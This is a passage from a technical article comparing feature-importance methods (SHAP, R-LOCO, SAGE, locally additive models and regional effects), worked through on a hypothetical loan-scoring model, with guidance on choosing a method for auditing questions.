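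SHAP's 41% on the first model is surprisingly low. By Amoukou and Brunel's formula, the exact SHAP value in that model is 0.75 times the feature's value for an active feature and 0.25 times for an inactive one. Ranking the features by those numbers would identify about 80% of the active ones. Part of R-LOCO's reported lead therefore probably comes from how the experiment estimated or scored the SHAP values, though R-LOCO still does better.

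They also tested the methods on real data about diabetes and California house prices by replacing each method's top-ranked features with zeros. On the diabetes data, replacing the features R-LOCO chose damaged the predictions most. On the housing data, R-LOCO did best for the top three features, and a rival regional method did slightly better after that.

#### Where the clusters can fail

For salaried applicants in the loan model, R-LOCO's scores would be 1 for income, 0.5 for employment status and 0 for savings if the clusters match the employment groups. The zero is correct because a model without savings predicts salaried applicants' outputs just as well. Applicants like A, whose income score is close to average, are harder to cluster correctly. A's numbers are 0.25 for income, 0 for savings and 0.56 for employment status. For a self-employed applicant with A's income and savings scores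 swapped, they are 0 for income, 0.25 for savings and 0.56 for employment status. An algorithm might well group these two applicants together, and the cluster's average would then assign savings some importance for A.

Amoukou and Brunel also describe a model on which their method fails. It outputs one feature unchanged for half the records and with its sign reversed for the other half, like the earlier lender who reverses the income rule for women. Squared errors are the same in both halves, so R-LOCO can't separate the two groups. They suggest adding the signed differences, $f(x) - f_{-j}(x)$, to each record's list, but this doesn't work when the feature is as often negative as positive. A man with an income score of 1 and a woman with a score of −1 both get an output of 1 and have identical lists, even with the signed differences added.

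Another weakness comes from correlated features. If a file lists both salary and income tax, a model trained without one can use the other, so both may score close to zero. These scores correctly indicate that the lender could do without either column alone, but they don't mean that the lender ignores income.

### SAGE and predictive value

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, address the problem of overlapping features by considering every subset. Their method, SAGE, applies the Shapley formula to the model's accuracy over the whole dataset:

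$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing, Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\big]$$

The loss $\ell$ measures prediction error, $Y$ is the real outcome, $f_\varnothing$ is the model's average output, and $f_S$ is its expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. So $v(S)$ is how much knowing those features reduces the error. Two perfectly correlated features share the credit equally, and two features that are useful only together both get some.

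Because SAGE uses real outcomes, it can show that the features a model relies on most don't help it predict. Suppose repayment were unrelated to the loan model's output. Mean absolute SHAP would not change, because it doesn't depend on outcomes. If the repayment measure also had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, SAGE with squared error would give −0.375, −0.375 and −0.25. The negative scores show that the lender would do better by predicting the average for everyone.

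SAGE uses approximations familiar from SHAP. The software samples random orders of the features and reports how uncertain the estimates are. The method defines unknown features by their conditional distribution, but the software draws them from their marginal distribution, so off-distribution inputs can affect SAGE too. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that drawing from the marginal distribution makes the scores reflect the model's mechanism more and the information in each feature less. *iSAGE* (2023), which adapts SAGE to streams of new data, makes the same point about SAGE's assumption that features are independent.

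SAGE doesn't look for groups. If repayment followed the loan model's rule exactly, SAGE's scores would be 0.375 for income, 0.375 for savings and 0.25 for employment status, which are no more revealing than the global SHAP chart. Calculating SHAP values of the loss for each record and averaging them gives the same scores, so one could try averaging over only the group of interest. The table shows what this and two alternatives would report for salaried applicants.

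| Calculation | Income | Savings | Employment status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average SHAP value of the loss, with everyone as background | 0.875 | −0.125 | 0.25 |
| R-LOCO, if its clusters match the employment groups | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| SAGE, using only salaried applicants throughout | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Savings has a negative score in the first row because knowing a salaried applicant's savings makes the prediction worse when employment status is unknown. This is true but hard to use. The last row better shows what predicts outcomes among salaried applicants, but the analyst has to know the group beforehand, and employment status contributes nothing because everyone in the group shares it.

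### Models built to be additive within regions

A lender that can replace its model could avoid much of this by choosing one with a simpler structure. A generalized additive model adds up one curve per feature, so charts of those curves show the whole calculation. But it can't represent interactions, so its best approximation of the loan model is half of income plus half of savings. Adding a surface for each interacting pair of features makes it more accurate but harder to read.

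*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes a compromise called a CALM. Each feature can have several curves, and simple conditions on the other features determine which one applies. Training begins with an accurate black-box model. The algorithm measures heterogeneity as GADGET does, grows a small tree for each feature with substantial interactions, and keeps only the trees that help reproduce the black box's outputs. It then fits the curves to the original data. The CALM makes the predictions itself, so its curves describe the actual calculation.

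On the bike data, a CALM with one split per feature closed 83% of the gap in error between a plain additive model and one with surfaces. On 24 datasets, CALMs were never less accurate than the additive baseline and matched or beat a leading model with surfaces on more than half. The CALMs typically needed about eight extra curves. In a study with 25 participants, people answered questions more accurately from a CALM's plots than from heatmaps of the surfaces.

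A CALM could represent the loan model exactly, with a sloping income curve for salaried applicants, a flat one for the self-employed, and the reverse for savings. The default training might not find this representation, because it grows trees only for features whose heterogeneity is at or above the median. Employment status has the highest heterogeneity, and income and savings are tied, so a small estimation error could put one of them below the median and leave it with a single average curve. An analyst with only three features should change that setting.

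The curves must also be read carefully. The curve for employment status would be flat, yet reclassifying A as self-employed would raise the output by 1.5, because different income and savings curves would then apply. The paper calls such effects hidden jumps and marks where they occur on each plot.

A CALM also can't include an interaction that the original black box missed. It explains only its own predictions, so if a bank has already refused people using another model, a CALM trained on the same data can't establish why.

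### Choosing a method by the question

For a question about how a model behaves, regional effects are usually the best place to start. They don't require real outcomes, they define groups by the input features, and they show whether an effect goes up or down. The analyst should report the remaining heterogeneity next to each curve and check the split on records not used to find it. Changing savings in a few hundred salaried applicants' files would then confirm that the model ignores savings for this group. If the analyst doesn't know where to look, clustering SHAP values can suggest groups to investigate, but these groups need support from the same kind of test.

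Finding out which information helps to predict the outcome requires a method that uses outcomes. SAGE suits a whole population or a group that the analyst can name, and R-LOCO can look for groups in which different features matter. A lender deciding whether to stop collecting tax records should use LOCO or R-LOCO, because they show how much worse its predictions would be if it dropped those records and kept everything else. A researcher who wants to know how much information the tax records contain should prefer SAGE's conditional definition, because if tax and salary are correlated, leaving out one feature at a time could make both look useless.

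An auditor comparing known groups, such as men and women, doesn't need an algorithm to find them. If the auditor has access to the model, they can plot each feature's curve separately for each group. For the lender who reverses the rule for women, the income curve would rise in one plot and fall in the other. Cohort Shapley is one of the few options for an auditor without access, because it needs only the records and the outputs. An auditor who uses it should publish the size of the smallest cohorts along with the scores, since a comparison of older women from one ethnic minority may depend on three or four people.
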